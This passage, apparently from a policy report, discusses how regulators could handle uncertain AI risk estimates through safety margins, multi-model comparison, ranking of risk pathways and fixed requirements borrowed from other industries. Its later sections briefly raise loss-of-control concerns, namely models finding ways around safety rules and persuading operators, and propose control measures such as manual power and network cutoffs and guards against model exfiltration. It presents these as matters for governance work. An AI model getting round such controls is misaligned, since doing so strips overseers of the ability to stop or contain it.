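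A pessimistic estimate gives little protection against a wrong model. If the regulator requires a tenfold margin, the calculated risk has to fall from 3 to 0.3 in 100,000, but a 1% chance that the model is flawed, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, still adds 10 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues likewise argue that choosing the most extreme values that fit the known data is not enough if the theory, model or calculation may be wrong.

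A margin in the safeguards is more useful than a margin in the calculation. For instance, a developer could protect a model as if it were one generation more capable than tests indicate. This would help if the tests underestimated the model, whatever the reason.

Analysts could test their upper bounds by setting similar ones for things people can count, such as next quarter's AI-enabled break-ins or the next model's test scores. If the bounds are 95th percentiles, about five in every 100 results should exceed them. If 20 do, the analysts are overconfident, and their bounds for catastrophes are probably too low as well. A good record would be weaker evidence that the catastrophe bounds are sound, since catastrophes may not follow the same patterns as minor incidents. Analysts could test the margins in safeguards by checking whether those margins still hold when a model turns out to be more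 capable than expected.

### Several models side by side

A regulator could also compare several risk models built on different assumptions, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. If the models broadly agree, the regulator can be more confident in their results. If they disagree, comparing them shows which assumption matters most. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models this way.

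Combining the results is harder. Suppose three models estimate a pathway's risk at 0.5, 3 and 40 in 100,000 a year. The simple average is 14.5, but without the highest estimate it is 1.75. If the pathway's budget is 3 in 100,000 a year, the choice of which models to include largely determines whether the pathway is within budget.

Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, because they see the outcome every day. AI analysts could weight models this way for common cybercrimes but not for catastrophes. Agreement between models can also be misleading if they share inputs. The workshop's participants raised this concern about using language models to simulate experts, since the language models may share biases and belong to the same class of systems whose risk they are estimating.

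An independent body could compare the models, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. Jackson and colleagues note that the panel's need for consensus has made it vulnerable to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI body should therefore publish each model's result alongside any agreed figure, so that readers can still see a high estimate if the negotiators settle on a lower one.

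If teams using different data and experts reached similar results for the same pathway without seeing each other's work, that would be good evidence for this approach. The combined estimate should also predict smaller incidents better than most of the individual models do.

### Using only the ranking

Two risk models may give estimates of total damage that differ a hundredfold, yet both predict that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. A regulator could then use the estimates to decide which pathways need the most work, without claiming to know whether any pathway is within its risk budget.

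An error that all the estimates share equally does not change the ranking of pathways. If every pathway is 100 times riskier than analysts think, the riskiest one is still first. Independent errors can change the order. Suppose each estimate has a 95th percentile 100 times its median. If one pathway's median is ten times another's, there is a 28% chance that the pathway with the higher median is less risky. With a thousandfold difference, the chance falls to 4%, so a ranking is informative only where the gaps are large.

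A ranking of pathways isn't enough to decide whether to stop, because even the least dangerous one may exceed the whole tolerance.

A ranking is trustworthy if independent teams put the same pathways at the top and the order stays the same when they change uncertain inputs. Where incidents happen often enough to be counted, the highest-ranked safeguard should also prevent more harm in practice than lower-ranked ones.

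### Letting estimates inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not to determine them, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. The estimates would help set capability thresholds, together with expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having backups for important safeguards. Even if an estimate implied that a capability threshold was too loose, a company could keep the threshold because the capability was very beneficial or because there were good reasons to distrust the estimate.

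Campos and colleagues prefer a strict rule that halts development when safeguards fall short. This rule is harder to evade, but it relies on the risk model to set the right level. The advice from Koessler and colleagues fits the present state of the evidence better, but its serious weakness is that a company can always find a good reason to distrust an inconvenient estimate of AI risk.

A regulator could reduce this problem by treating high and low estimates differently. If an estimate were above the limit, the company would have to add safeguards, delay the release, or publish its reasons for disagreeing and convince an outside reviewer. An estimate below the limit would not be enough for approval. This difference in treatment follows from the argument about flawed models, since a modeling error can much more easily undermine a very low estimate than a high one. Companies would also gain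 less from producing a low number.

Records of past decisions would show whether the estimates affect what the company does. Some high estimates should have led to a delay or a stronger safeguard that the company had not already planned. If it dismissed every estimate that would have cost it money, the estimates had no influence. Reviewers should also check, a year or two later, whether the company's reasons for dismissing an estimate turned out to be right.

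### Fixed requirements alongside the numbers

Touzet and colleagues compared five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all combine probabilities with requirements that apply however unlikely the danger is. A reactor's emergency cooling must prevent core damage after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst possible single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. Banks must survive a simulated recession that regulators choose.

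Banks rely mostly on probabilities, with the simulated recessions as a backstop, while the submarine programme relies almost entirely on fixed requirements. Even the submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology that has no record yet, as they do for the risk of fire from lithium-ion batteries. AI is in roughly the same position, though a fire on a submarine is much easier to study than an AI catastrophe.

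Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms can't happen. They explain why nobody can prove this for current models. Engineers can list the main accidents that a reactor must survive, but a general-purpose model has too many possible behaviours for such a list. A model may also find ways around a safety rule, and developers can't safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for more research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

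Such research would be valuable but would not make the probability zero. Ord and colleagues note that a proof that something is impossible holds only if its assumptions are correct. For example, a mathematical proof about a model might leave out what the model's operators can be persuaded to do.

Regulators could start with requirements for the systems around the models, without waiting for proofs about the models themselves. For example, they could require that staff can cut a model's power and network connections by hand, or that no single person can copy the model out of the company. Engineers can test these requirements directly. Like the yes-or-no steps for space missions, they don't add up to a total risk, so the regulator would still need risk estimates to judge whether they are enough. The regulator could impose stricter requirements if the estimated risk is high, but should never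 excuse a developer from the basic ones because it is low.

A regulator can first test a fixed requirement by having skilled outsiders try to defeat it with the most capable models available. Incident records can then show whether the requirement protects people from errors in the risk model, which it does if it stops some incidents that the model had missed or rated as negligible. If incidents keep getting past it, the regulator needs a stronger requirement, however low the calculated risk is.
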